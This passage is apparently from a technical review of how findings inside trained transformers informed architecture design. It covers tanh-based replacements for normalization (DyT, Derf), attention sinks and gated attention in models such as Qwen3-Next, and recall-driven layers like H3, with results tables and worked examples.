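The network learns one number α for each layer, along with the usual γ and β. DyT transforms each input separately, without calculating averages. With α = 0.5, the tanh part turns inputs of 0.1, 2 and 50 into 0.05, 0.76 and 1.00.

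The researchers trained each model twice, once with its usual normalization and once with DyT. They measured image generation with FID, which compares generated pictures with real ones. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Measure | Normalization | DyT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, images | Top-1 accuracy | 82.3% | 82.5% |
| ViT-L, images | Top-1 accuracy | 83.1% | 83.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L, images | Top-1 accuracy | 84.3% | 84.4% |
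| DiT-B, image generation | FID | 64.9 | 63.9 |
| DiT-XL, image generation | FID | 19.9 | 20.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, speech | Validation loss | 1.92 | 1.91 |
| HyenaDNA, DNA sequences | Accuracy | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| LLaMA 7B, text | Training loss | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| LLaMA 70B, text | Training loss | 1.45 | 1.45 |

Models without normalization layers mostly performed as well as models with them, even though many engineers had considered the layers indispensable. The practical gain was an 8.2% reduction in time per training pass for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

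Further experiments supported the idea about squashing. With α but without tanh, ViT-B reached 61.0% accuracy before training broke down. Replacing tanh with a function that clips values to between −1 and 1 gave 82.2%. Zhu and colleagues also found that α rose when the spread of the incoming values fell, and vice versa. The network had learned a rough form of normalization, with one scale for the whole layer instead of one for each position.

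Language models performed noticeably better with a carefully chosen starting value of α, but the idea behind DyT didn't provide a way to calculate it. The only way to find it was to train each model several times on 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and compare the losses. The best values were 0.8 in attention layers and 0.2 elsewhere for the 7-billion-parameter model, but 0.2 and 0.05 for the largest one. In preliminary experiments, DyT also did not work well as a replacement for batch normalization in ResNets.

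### A search for a better curve

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, asked which features of the curve matter. The team included two members of the earlier one. They trained ViT-B many times, changing one property of the function at a time:

- Shifting the curve up, down or sideways by half a unit did little harm, but shifting it by two units made training fail.
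- Functions that keep growing slowly still worked, with slightly lower accuracy. A straight line failed.
- A flat stretch around zero reduced accuracy, and a wide one made training fail.
- Functions that rise and then fall again did worse. A sine wave reached 81.6%, compared with 82.5% for tanh.

They then tested 16 functions that satisfied all four requirements. The curves look nearly alike, yet ViT-B's accuracy ranged from 81.4% to 82.8%. The winner was erf, an S-shaped function from statistics, which gave a layer called Derf:

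Derf(x) = γ erf(αx + s) + β

where s is a learned shift. Derf beat both normalization and DyT on images, speech and DNA, usually by a small margin. On GPT-2, a small language model, it only matched layer normalization, with a loss of 2.94, while DyT did slightly worse at 2.97. Chen and colleagues had used controlled experiments to narrow down the candidates, but they found the best one by trying them all.

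Models using Derf or DyT fitted the training data slightly worse than models using normalization. Chen and colleagues suggest that a fixed curve is less adaptable, which limits overfitting and improves results on new data. If so, the advantage should shrink or disappear when a model has plenty of training data.

### Trouble with language models

Verma (2026) found this pattern in models similar to GPT-2 in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* In a 64-million-parameter model trained on only 1 million tokens, DyT reduced the validation loss by 27.3%, because the ordinary model had memorised the text. With 118 million tokens, DyT increased the loss by 18.8%. An ordinary model with heavy dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off units to prevent overfitting, had about the same loss as DyT in that setting. DyT was also unreliable in a small Llama-style model, where two of six training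 runs made no progress.

In *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?*, Abouzeid (2026) tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama-style model with two optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes.

| Layer | Validation loss with AdamW | Validation loss with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| DyT | 4.20 | 3.54 |
| Derf | 4.19 | 4.29 |

AdamW is the usual optimizer, but Muon, a newer one, works better with RMSNorm. That advantage vanished with Derf. Abouzeid traced the failure to Muon's faster growth of the weights, which pushed 83% of the values in one deep layer to the flat ends of Derf's curve, where inputs of 10 and 100 give the same output. Under AdamW, the figure was 10%. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.3 closed about 80% of the gap to RMSNorm, so in this case diagnosing what was happening inside the network pointed to an effective fix.

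Neither study repeats the original experiments at their original scale. Verma trained models on fewer than two tokens per parameter. The usual guideline is about 20, and Zhu and colleagues used about 29 for their smallest LLaMA. Abouzeid trained for only 1,000 steps and started DyT's α at 0.5 in attention layers and 0.3 elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues had found 1.0 and 0.5 best for models of that width, so poor tuning could explain part of DyT's deficit. Still, a replacement that needs the right α, optimizer and amount of data is much less convenient than normalization, which works almost everywhere.

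Large language models appear to have kept normalization. *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) lists RMSNorm in Gemma 3 and Olmo 3. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, a survey of open models updated in April 2026, lists changes since GPT-2 in position encoding, attention and activation functions, but describes the models as otherwise structurally very similar. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) tests a model with 24.6 billion parameters that keeps its normalization layers and adds a gate after each one. Companies that don't publish their designs may have chosen differently. Work on replacements continues at a smaller scale. *LENS* (2026), for example, uses small image benchmarks and the Pythia language models. DyT has also been useful in interpretability research, where *SCALAR* (2025) uses it in toy language models because it treats each number separately and is therefore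 easier to analyse.

### Imitating a layer without explaining it

DyT shows that looking inside trained networks can lead to simpler designs. Zhu and colleagues noticed a pattern, guessed which part of it mattered and built a simpler layer that did the same job. Two older methods, Fixup and SkipInit, are meant to make normalization unnecessary by choosing starting weights that prevent large gradients. With ViT-B and tuned learning rates for all three methods, Fixup reached 77.2% accuracy and SkipInit 74.1%, compared with 82.8% for DyT.

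The design of DyT relied on a description of what the normalization layer does to its inputs. It didn't depend on whether normalization helps by smoothing the loss surface or for some other reason. So designers can improve a part without knowing why it works, which weakens premise 3, although in this case they did need to know what the part was doing.

The plots show only how numbers pass forward through the layer, but training depends on the gradients that pass back. *SeeDNorm* (2025) argues that RMSNorm adjusts these gradients to the size of the input, which DyT cannot do. Some proposed repairs bring back measurements of size. Abouzeid's most effective one gave Derf a running estimate of its inputs' spread, and *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) uses each token's statistics to set the range of tanh.

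Derf's better results probably do not come from imitating normalization more closely. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMSNorm and shows that a related function treats extreme values more like normalization than tanh does. Chen and colleagues included a function of this type, x/√(x² + 1), in their search. It scored 82.3% with ViT-B, the same as layer normalization, and nearly matched layer normalization on one of the two image generators. Derf did better on all three models.

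The idea that squashing makes normalization indispensable also needs qualifying. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports replacing all 25 normalization layers in a trained language model about the size of GPT-2 with fixed linear functions, which do not squash. The layers were replaced one at a time while training continued, and the loss rose by only 0.0087, to 3.2056. Zhu and colleagues had found that training from scratch breaks down without squashing, so squashing seems to matter while a network is learning but very little once it has learned, a difference that plots of finished networks could not have revealed.

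## Attention sinks: from an oddity in trained models to a changed layer

In many language models, the attention heads give a large share of their weight to the first token of the text, whatever that token is, although nobody designed them to. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, measured this share at 46.7% on average in a model with 15 billion parameters, and at 83% in one of its layers. Researchers call a token that attracts weight in this way an attention sink. They now have a fairly detailed account of how sinks form, and some of the largest open models contain an extra component that nearly removes them, but it is less clear that the account led to the component.

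### Why an idle head needs somewhere to look

Because softmax weights sum to one, an attention head must give weight to some tokens even when none are relevant. Suppose a head searches the text so far for an unmatched opening bracket, and that text is four tokens with no brackets. All four tokens match badly and get a score of −2. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so each token receives a weight of 0.25, just as it would if all four had matched perfectly. The layer then adds the average of four irrelevant values to the vector at the current position.

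Training can solve this problem by giving the first token a score of 3 while the other three stay at −2. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e⁻² about 0.135, the first token's weight is 20.1 / (20.1 + 3 × 0.135) = 0.98. If its value vector is close to zero, so is the head's output, and the position's vector passes through almost unchanged. When an opening bracket appears, with a score of 8, it gets 99% of the weight. The first token is convenient for this because each position in a language model can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the first token is the only one that every position can attend to.

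Xiao and colleagues named the phenomenon in 2023, while looking for an efficient way to process endless streams of text. One method keeps only the most recent tokens in memory. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) recount in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that this worked until the first few tokens dropped out. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, then rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping four initial tokens permanently in memory was enough to bring it back down, although they carried almost no meaning. The bracket example suggests why. Without the first token, the other three would each get a third of the weight, and the head would start adding irrelevant values again.

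### Image patches and registers

Vision transformers develop sinks too, sometimes on image patches. In 2023, Darcet and colleagues found that some uninformative patches had unusually large vectors, and concluded that the network was using them to store and process information about the whole image. They added a few blank tokens, called registers, to the input to give the network a dedicated place for this work. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues argued that the registers don't have to be trained.

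Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found that sinks in vision transformers serve two functions. Some let a head do nothing, as in the bracket example. Others broadcast, meaning that many positions read the same token and receive the same substantial update. The two look identical in a plot of attention weights, but a do-nothing sink has a value vector close to zero, while a broadcasting sink has one of ordinary length. In the largest DINOv2 model, do-nothing sinks appeared mostly in the early and middle layers and broadcasting sinks in the deeper ones.

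Fesser and colleagues then tested this interpretation by changing the value vectors. Setting a do-nothing sink's value to zero made little difference to the final representation of the image, but giving it an ordinary patch's value was disruptive. Zeroing a broadcasting sink's value had a large effect. Replacing it with a sink value from a different image had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary patch's value, so most of what these sinks broadcast is the same for every image. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they mainly store information about the particular image being processed.

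In a DINOv2 model with registers, the registers had taken over most of the attention weight that had gone to patches. Both kinds of sink were still there, now on the registers, so registers clean up the patches without changing how the heads work.

### How a first token becomes a sink

Sinks usually occur together with a few extremely large values in the vectors of a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) described these values, which are thousands of times larger than the rest and appear almost exclusively on the first token and on delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how they arise and how attention heads come to rely on them.

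The process starts because the first token can attend only to itself. The attention layer therefore applies the same fixed linear transformation to it in every text, which turns its vector towards one particular direction. In the seven Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues examined, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but rarely did so in other positions. Delimiters produce them in a similar way, because some early heads make them attend mostly to themselves.

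An early feed-forward block then amplifies whatever points in that direction. For the few entries concerned, its output is approximately

λ(s · h)²

where h is the normalized input, s the trigger direction (a vector of length 1) and λ a large constant. Normalization gives h a length of √d, where d is the number of entries, and d is 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. An input that points exactly along s therefore has a squared product of 4,096, compared with about 1 for an input in a random direction. Because transformer layers add their outputs to the vector instead of replacing it, the huge values persist until a late block adds equally huge values with the opposite sign. Qwen3 8B has 72 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Block 14 introduces the extreme values and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them.

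In between, every attention layer receives a normalized copy of the vector. For example, two made-up tokens might have the vectors (1000, 500, 1, −2) and (2000, 1000, −3, 1). RMSNorm divides each by its length and multiplies by √4, which makes them almost identical, at about (1.79, 0.89, 0, 0). The resulting vector hardly varies from text to text, so a head can learn to produce queries that match this vector's key whenever no other token's key matches.

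### Removing one effect and keeping the other

Extreme values help create sinks in existing models, but they may not be necessary. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, and changed one thing at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how widespread sinks are. Sandwich normalization adds a second normalization at the end of each block, and DyT is the tanh layer that replaces normalization.

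| Model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DyT | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One gate for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |

Sandwich normalization and DyT removed most of the extreme values but left the sinks in place. With DyT, sinks became more common, and the first token remained the default target through some other mechanism. When Sun and colleagues stopped training the model on predictions near the start of a text, sinks became much rarer while the extreme values grew tenfold. They conclude that the two usually occur together because of how designers arrange normalization in standard transformers, and that neither requires the other.

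Sun and colleagues observed that heads with sinks mostly attend to nearby tokens, and they propose that the sink lets such a head ignore distant text when only the last few words matter. The experiment with later positions seems consistent with this, since a model that never has to predict from a short context would have less use for a sink. Head size also matters. With 8 numbers per head instead of 128, the sink ratio was only 4.1%, but perplexity rose to 11.3. The ratio was presumably low because such a small space leaves little room to keep the sink's key apart from the others.

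This mechanistic account is strong when judged by how well it predicts what happens when a part changes. These comparisons measured quality only by perplexity, so its claim that either effect can be removed without loss of quality has been shown only for that measure.

### A gate after attention

Qiu and colleagues, most of them in Alibaba's Qwen team, gave heads a direct way to contribute nothing. Their layer multiplies the output of attention by a gate:

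Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the output of the heads, X is the vector at the current position, and W is a table of learned weights. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The gate lets through about 5% of an entry of Y when the matching entry of XW is −3, and about 95% when it is 3. The head in the bracket example could now spread its attention weight evenly over four useless tokens and still add almost nothing, because the gate would shrink the result.

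The team compared more than 30 variants. Most were mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. In these models, each token passes through only part of the network. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Variant | Perplexity | MMLU | Attention on first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 58.79 | 46.7% |
| Gate for each number in the output | 5.761 | 60.82 | 4.8% |
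| Gate for each head | 5.792 | 60.05 | 7.3% |
| Gate shared by all heads | 5.801 | 60.06 | 30.1% |
| Gate on the values, before attention | 5.820 | 59.17 | 29.7% |
| Gate that ignores the input | 5.917 | 59.02 | 36.4% |
| Gate that never closes beyond one half | 5.900 | 60.05 | 45.1% |

The improvement does not come from extra parameters. The best gate adds 201 million of them, but adding the same number through more heads only reduced perplexity to 5.953. A single gate per head adds just 1.6 million and does nearly as well as the best one.

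A shared gate leaves much of the sink in place because heads are idle at different positions. One head may have found its bracket at a position where another has nothing to read. The gate has to stay open for the first head, so the second still needs a sink. Suppose each of 32 heads is independently busy at a tenth of the positions. All 32 are idle together at only 0.9³² of positions, or about 3%, and a shared gate could close without losing anything only at those positions. In Qiu and colleagues' models, the shared gate let through 27% of the signal on average, compared with 12% for separate gates. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern with a simpler shared gate, which left a sink ratio of 31.2%.

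The table also shows that most of the improvement in perplexity must come from something other than removing the sink, even though removing it is the most natural explanation. The shared gate gives 85% of the improvement but leaves almost two thirds of the sink. The gate that never closes more than halfway leaves practically the whole sink and still gives almost half of the improvement.

Qiu and colleagues identify a second factor, nonlinearity. In ordinary attention, each head multiplies its input by one table of weights to get the values, averages them, and multiplies the result by a second table to produce its output. With only an average between them, the two linear steps are equivalent to a single one of limited capacity, and a gate between them removes that limit. If this is right, other nonlinear operations in the same place should help, and a gate after the second table should not.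 Normalizing each head separately in that place reduced perplexity to 5.847 with almost no extra parameters, while the late gate barely changed perplexity, leaving it at 6.017. Both results fit the explanation, though the team did not predict them in advance.

Gains were smaller in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, where the team narrowed other layers to keep the total size equal. After 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity was 6.130 with the gate and 6.180 without it. The gate also made training more stable. In one 48-layer setting, raising the learning rate by half made the model without the gate diverge, while the gated model trained normally and slightly improved. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because the gate shrinks the extreme activations, from 1,053 to 94 in the larger models, which should reduce rounding errors in the 16-bit arithmetic that training uses.

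### Longer texts

The clearest practical benefit appeared when Qiu and colleagues tested the models on texts longer than those used in training. They trained both versions on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then extended the limit to 128,000 without further training by using YaRN, a method that rescales how the model encodes positions. They tested the models on RULER, a benchmark of retrieval and reasoning in long texts.

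| Text length | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens, before extension | 88.9 | 90.6 |
| 32,000 tokens, before extension | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| 4,000 tokens, after extension | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 32,000 tokens, after extension | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64,000 tokens, after extension | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 tokens, after extension | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Before the extension, the gate made almost no difference at 32,000 tokens, so a sink doesn't seem to harm a model at lengths it was trained on. The extension lowered the ungated model's score at that length by more than half, and the gated model's by only 7 points.

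Qiu and colleagues suspect that the ungated model depends on a finely balanced gap between the sink's score and those of other tokens. Rescaling the positions would upset this balance, but would have less effect on a gate computed from the current vector. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory of this. A direct test would be to extend the context of models with partial gates, such as the shared one, and see whether the loss grows with the size of the remaining sink.

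### What current models use

Alibaba put the gate into Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, has it in 24 of its 93 layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. SGLang, a software project for running language models, describes these layers as ordinary softmax attention over the whole text with a gate on the output. The other 69 layers use linear attention, which needs less computation. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November 2026 and kept the gates, but its 24 gated layers now attend to at most 2,048 selected tokens at a time. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B also has gated attention.

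OpenAI's gpt-oss models, from 2025, deal with idle heads inside the softmax. Each head learns a number b and adds eᵇ to the denominator, so that the weight of token t with score s(t) becomes

weight(t) = exp(s(t)) / (Σ exp(s(j)) + exp(b))

The weights no longer have to sum to one. The extra term works like an invisible first token whose value is zero. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) contains a short proof that this is the same as computing ordinary attention and multiplying the result by a gate,

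g = σ(log Σ exp(s(j)) − b)

With b = 3 and four tokens that all score −2, the gate is 0.03 and the head contributes almost nothing. If one token scores 8 instead, the gate rises to 0.99.

The two designs are therefore more similar than they look, but the gate in gpt-oss opens when some token matches the query well, while Qiu and colleagues' gate depends on the vector at the current position and can close even when there is a strong match. The learned bias in gpt-oss also gives each head a single gate value, whereas the best variant in their comparison has a separate value for every number in the head's output.

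### A small test that failed

In September 2026, Rizwan and colleagues trained four models of about one million parameters each to see whether the new mechanisms remove sinks. The models had to find a planted pair of symbols in a sequence of 96 tokens and return one of them. Attention on the first token was 31.6% without the gate and 26.1% with it. This drop is far smaller than the ninefold reduction in the 15-billion-parameter model, and much smaller than the variation between random seeds. Three runs of the ungated model that differed only in their seeds gave 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%.

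This is weak evidence against gating, because the gates never learned to close. After 1,500 training steps they let through 69% of the signal on average, compared with 12% in Qiu and colleagues' model. Qiu and colleagues had already tested a similar gate, one that never closes more than halfway. It let through 65% and left the sink at 45.1%. The small models fit the pattern that a gate removes the sink only if it is nearly shut much of the time. They also show that adding a gate to an architecture doesn't guarantee that training will use it.

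In a control experiment from the same study, Rizwan and colleagues trained the ungated model to predict only the final answer instead of every token in the sequence. Attention on the first token fell to 4.9%, with hardly any variation between runs, and the model retrieved the answer about as often as before. At most positions in a sequence, the head has nothing useful to attend to, and the control no longer penalised the model for its predictions there. Together with Sun and colleagues' experiment on later positions, this is good evidence that sinks depend on which predictions a model has to make. The architecture also matters, since a gate removes most of the sink from large models with the same objective. Rizwan and colleagues' claim that the training objective produces the sink, "not the architecture", is therefore too strong.

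They also point out that Moonshot advertises a window of one million tokens for Kimi K3, but published measurements of sinks stop at 128,000. Rizwan and colleagues have committed in advance to criteria for testing the released weights. They will count the sink as fixed if the first token gets less than 5% of the attention at every length up to a million tokens, and as not fixed if it gets more than 20% at any length in that range.

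### The gate as a filter on one direction

The explanation that Qiu and colleagues gave, that a sparse gate filters out irrelevant context, leaves open why it should affect the sink more than everything else. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, offered an answer in November 2026. If every position gives most of its weight to the first token, every position receives nearly the same vector. The table of outputs Y then consists mostly of one pattern repeated down the page, which shows up as an unusually large eigenvalue of YYᵀ/d. Random matrix theory gives the largest eigenvalue that pure noise would produce,

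(1 + √(n/d))²

for n positions and d standardized features, or 2.25 for 512 positions and 2,048 features. Anything well above this limit is structure.

In a gated Qwen model with about a billion parameters, the strongest pattern before the gate often lined up with the sink, and after the gate it was weaker and much less aligned. After putting all features on the same scale, Kim, Shin and Park also found that patterns closely aligned with the sink kept 74% of their strength through the gate, while others kept 94.5%. When they replaced the detailed gate with its average at each position, the patterns kept 96% and 99%, so most of the selective effect comes from scaling the numbers within a head's output by different amounts.

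The effect is real but modest. Without the rescaling, the gate cut both groups to between 4% and 5% of their original energy, so it did not selectively suppress the sink. The main theorem proves only that a gate cannot strengthen such a pattern, which follows almost directly from multiplying by numbers between 0 and 1. The derivation also assumes that the first token's value is statistically similar to all the others, but a do-nothing sink has a value close to zero.

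The second half of the paper concerns training and is more useful. Every position that attends to the first token also sends a gradient back to it, so a sink accumulates gradients from the whole text. The gradient for the first token's value v₁ is

∇v₁ = Σ a(t) Γ(t) δ(t)

where a(t) is the weight that position t gives to the first token, δ(t) the gradient arriving at that position and Γ(t) its gate. A nearly closed gate makes the corresponding term small even if the attention weight stays large. In the ungated version of Pythia-410M, the first token's gradient was 25 times the average for other tokens, and in the gated version it was 6 times the average. The largest activation fell from 320 to 67. Earlier research had suggested that concentrated gradients of this kind cause massive activations during training. If so, this would explain why the gate reduces them as well, but Kim, Shin and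 Park did not test that step separately.

### Which came first

Registers were designed in response to a diagnosis. Darcet and colleagues saw that the model was using patch tokens for a purpose they were not meant for, and added extra tokens to serve that purpose instead. The gate in Qwen was found by experiment, and the analysis of sinks came afterwards. Qiu and colleagues had noticed that an earlier design, which used gates to choose between attention heads, retained much of its gain even when there was only one option. To isolate what gates contribute, they tried them in five places and several forms, and kept the version with the best perplexity and benchmark scores.

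This counts against premise 3, the idea that better designs depend on knowing a network's strategy. However, the search was deliberate. The team tested a few variations on one layer, controlled for the number of parameters, and then ran further experiments to find out which property of the best-performing gate mattered.

*Quantizable Transformers: Removing Outliers by Helping Attention Heads Do Nothing* (2023) complicates the case, because its title already contains the diagnosis. Bondarenko and colleagues wanted to store models with fewer bits per number, which extreme values make difficult. They added a gate to softmax attention and found that it reduced both the outliers and the concentration of attention in BERT, an early language model, and in vision transformers. Understanding had therefore led to nearly the same layer two years before the Qwen team arrived at it by comparison. Qiu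 and colleagues added evidence that it improves large language models, and adoption followed.

Researchers have since used the diagnosis to design further changes, with mixed results. Fesser and colleagues reasoned that a gate helps a head do nothing but doesn't help it broadcast. They trained vision transformers with and without gates. The gate eliminated the do-nothing sinks, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per picture. They then added a separate channel for broadcasting and a penalty for broadcasting through attention. With both the gate and the channel, broadcasting sinks fell to 0.53 per picture.

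| Variant | ImageNet | ADE20K | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.2 | 21.2 | 60.1 |
| Gate | 61.0 | 21.6 | 59.5 |
| Channel and penalty | 54.9 | 18.1 | 52.7 |
| Gate, channel and penalty | 60.6 | 21.7 | 61.0 |

The last two columns show how well a simple classifier can label every pixel from the network's features. The combination did best on both, by small margins. Adding the channel without the gate left very few broadcasting sinks but gave the worst results on all three tests. A designer who tried to minimise the number of sinks would therefore have chosen the wrong network.

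Hang, Yao and colleagues report a more successful use in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026). They found that starting training from much smaller random weights improved small language models but lowered the loss by only 0.003 at 1.5 billion parameters. Looking for the reason, they found that small starting weights made the sink stronger, raising attention on the first token by about 11 percentage points, and that a tiny constant in the normalization formula was hiding the difference in scale. After they reduced that constant, adding the gate lowered the loss by 0.047 with small starting weights but by only 0.004 with the usual ones. With the smaller constant and the gate, small starting weights raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 22.5 to 25.0.

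Someone testing these changes one at a time would probably have dropped them all, since each does very little without the others. A search over combinations could have found the same recipe, but it would have needed many more training runs.

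## Recall in context: designing cheaper alternatives to attention

The Qwen team found its gate by comparing variants and explained it afterwards, but in work on recall the explanation came first. In 2021 and 2022, interpretability researchers described how transformers look up something that occurred earlier in a text. Designers who wanted a replacement for attention that needs less compute used this description to decide what it had to be able to do. This is the most direct attempt so far to turn a finding about trained networks into new architectures.

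### Induction heads

If a text mentions Tim Rice once and "Tim" comes up again a page later, a good language model predicts "Rice" next. Researchers attribute this ability in transformers mainly to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues argued that these heads account for most of in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from its input text without any change to its weights.

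A task called associative recall isolates the ability. The model reads pairs of a key and a value, then one of the keys again, and has to return its value:

A 4 B 3 C 6 A → 4

The pairs change at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising them doesn't help. A transformer finds the answer with two attention heads in successive layers.

At every position, the head in the earlier layer attends to the previous position and copies the identity of the token there. The vector at the 4 then encodes both the 4 and the A before it, the vector at the 3 encodes the 3 and the B before it, and so on.

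At the final A, the head in the later layer, which is the induction head itself, produces a query that matches the keys of positions preceded by an A. Only the 4 follows an A. If this match scores 6 and the other six positions score 0, the 4 gets 98.5% of the attention weight. The head then copies the 4, which raises the logit for 4. This requires the earlier head, because without it nothing at the position of the 4 would show that an A came before it.

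### Why attention is expensive, and what a fixed memory loses

The final A had to compare its query with seven keys. In a text of N tokens, each position compares its query with its own key and all earlier ones, which makes N(N + 1)/2 comparisons per head. That is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 2 million for 2,000, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. The model also keeps every key and value in memory while it generates text. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that one ordinary attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model needs 512 megabytes for a 32,000-token text. A layer with fixed-size memory needs about 1 megabyte, however long the text is.

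Linear attention is a simple layer of this kind. It stores all pairs in one table M, adding the product of value v and key k for each new pair, and reads the table with a query q:

M(new) = M(old) + vkᵀ

output = Mq

Suppose keys consist of two numbers, with A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and values are single numbers. Storing 4 under A and 3 under B gives M = (4, 3). Reading with A correctly returns 4, and reading with B correctly returns 3. But any third key must overlap with at least one of the first two. If C = (0.71, 0.71), storing 6 under it changes M to about (8.2, 7.2), and reading with A now returns 8.2 instead of 4. At most d keys of d numbers can be perpendicular to one another, so interference is unavoidable with more than d pairs.

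Better rules for writing to the table reduce interference, but no rule removes the limit. With m keys and V possible values for each, there are Vᵐ sets of pairs, while a memory of b bits has only 2ᵇ states. If b is smaller than m log₂V, two different sets must leave the memory in the same state, so the model will answer some question about one of them wrongly. Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a more general version in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026). Stacking layers helps only by adding their bits of memory together, and the memory required still grows with the amount to recall even if the model needs to be right only half the time.

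In practice, interference starts well before the memory reaches this limit. The fixed memory in one layer of Olmo Hybrid contains about 550,000 16-bit numbers, enough in theory for several hundred thousand pairs. In *Direct access attention*, Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer models of equal size on associative recall. Ordinary attention had perfect accuracy up to 512 pairs, the most they tested. Linear attention, with 22 heads and 12-number keys, had room for 264 pairs without interference, and its accuracy at 512 pairs was 34%.

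### H3: building in the missing abilities

State space models are another family of layers with fixed memory. They update a state x with each input u and compute an output y from it:

x(i) = Ax(i − 1) + Bu(i)

y(i) = Cx(i) + Du(i)

Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. By 2022 these models did very well on audio and time series but lagged behind transformers on language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022) gave two-layer models two small tests from research on induction heads. One was associative recall with a vocabulary of ten tokens. In the other, the model had to output the token that had followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. They also trained 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters on web text.

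| Model | Recall after a marker | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | | | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | | | 19.6 |

S4D and Gated State Spaces were existing state space models. From their failures, Fu and colleagues inferred that two abilities were missing, remembering which token came after a particular event and comparing tokens across the sequence. They designed the H3 layer to supply both:

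output = Q ⊙ diagonal(shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are queries, keys and values, as in attention, and ⊙ multiplies element by element. "Shift" is a state space model that moves its contents along by one place at each step, turning (a, b, c) into (0, a, b), so it holds the most recent inputs. "Diagonal" is a state space model that can retain something for the rest of the sequence. At the 4 in the recall task, the shift memory supplies the key of the preceding A, and multiplying by V associates that key with the value 4. The diagonal memory stores the result. When A appears again, multiplying by Q retrieves the 4. The shift memory thus performs the function of the earlier attention head, and the multiplication by Q replaces the matching.

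H3 came within 0.4 points of the transformer, while the better of the two older models trailed it by 3.4. This is good evidence for premise 4, that interpretability should guide design, because Fu and colleagues used toy tasks to identify an ability the older models lacked, built it into a layer, and got a better model of real text.

The last two rows of the table weaken the case. Gated State Spaces had almost failed the marker test, yet when both models had two attention layers, it did nearly as well as H3, and both beat the transformer. H3's careful design lowered perplexity by 3 points without attention, but by only 0.2 with it. Researchers have studied associative recall in artificial networks since 1969, and the work on induction heads added a reason to think that it matters for language.

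### Zoology: where the remaining gap is

H3 and its successors suggested that cheap layers had nearly caught up. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, checked this by training 17 language models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters on the same data, the Pile. Most of the cheap ones used gated convolutions, a class that includes H3 and two other designs, Hyena and RWKV. A convolution gives each position a weighted sum of earlier inputs,

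y(i) = Σ k(j) ⊙ u(i − j)

where the weights k(j) depend on the distance j but not on the text. Gating then multiplies the result by another quantity computed from the input. These models still trailed attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity.

To locate the gap, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues picked out tokens that a model could predict by recall, such as the second "Rice" in a text about Tim Rice. They counted a token if it completed a two-word sequence that had occurred earlier in the text but was rare in the training data, because a model may have memorised common sequences. These tokens made up 6.4% of the total but accounted for 82% of the gap on average. On them, a transformer with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41, better than the 3.43 of a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

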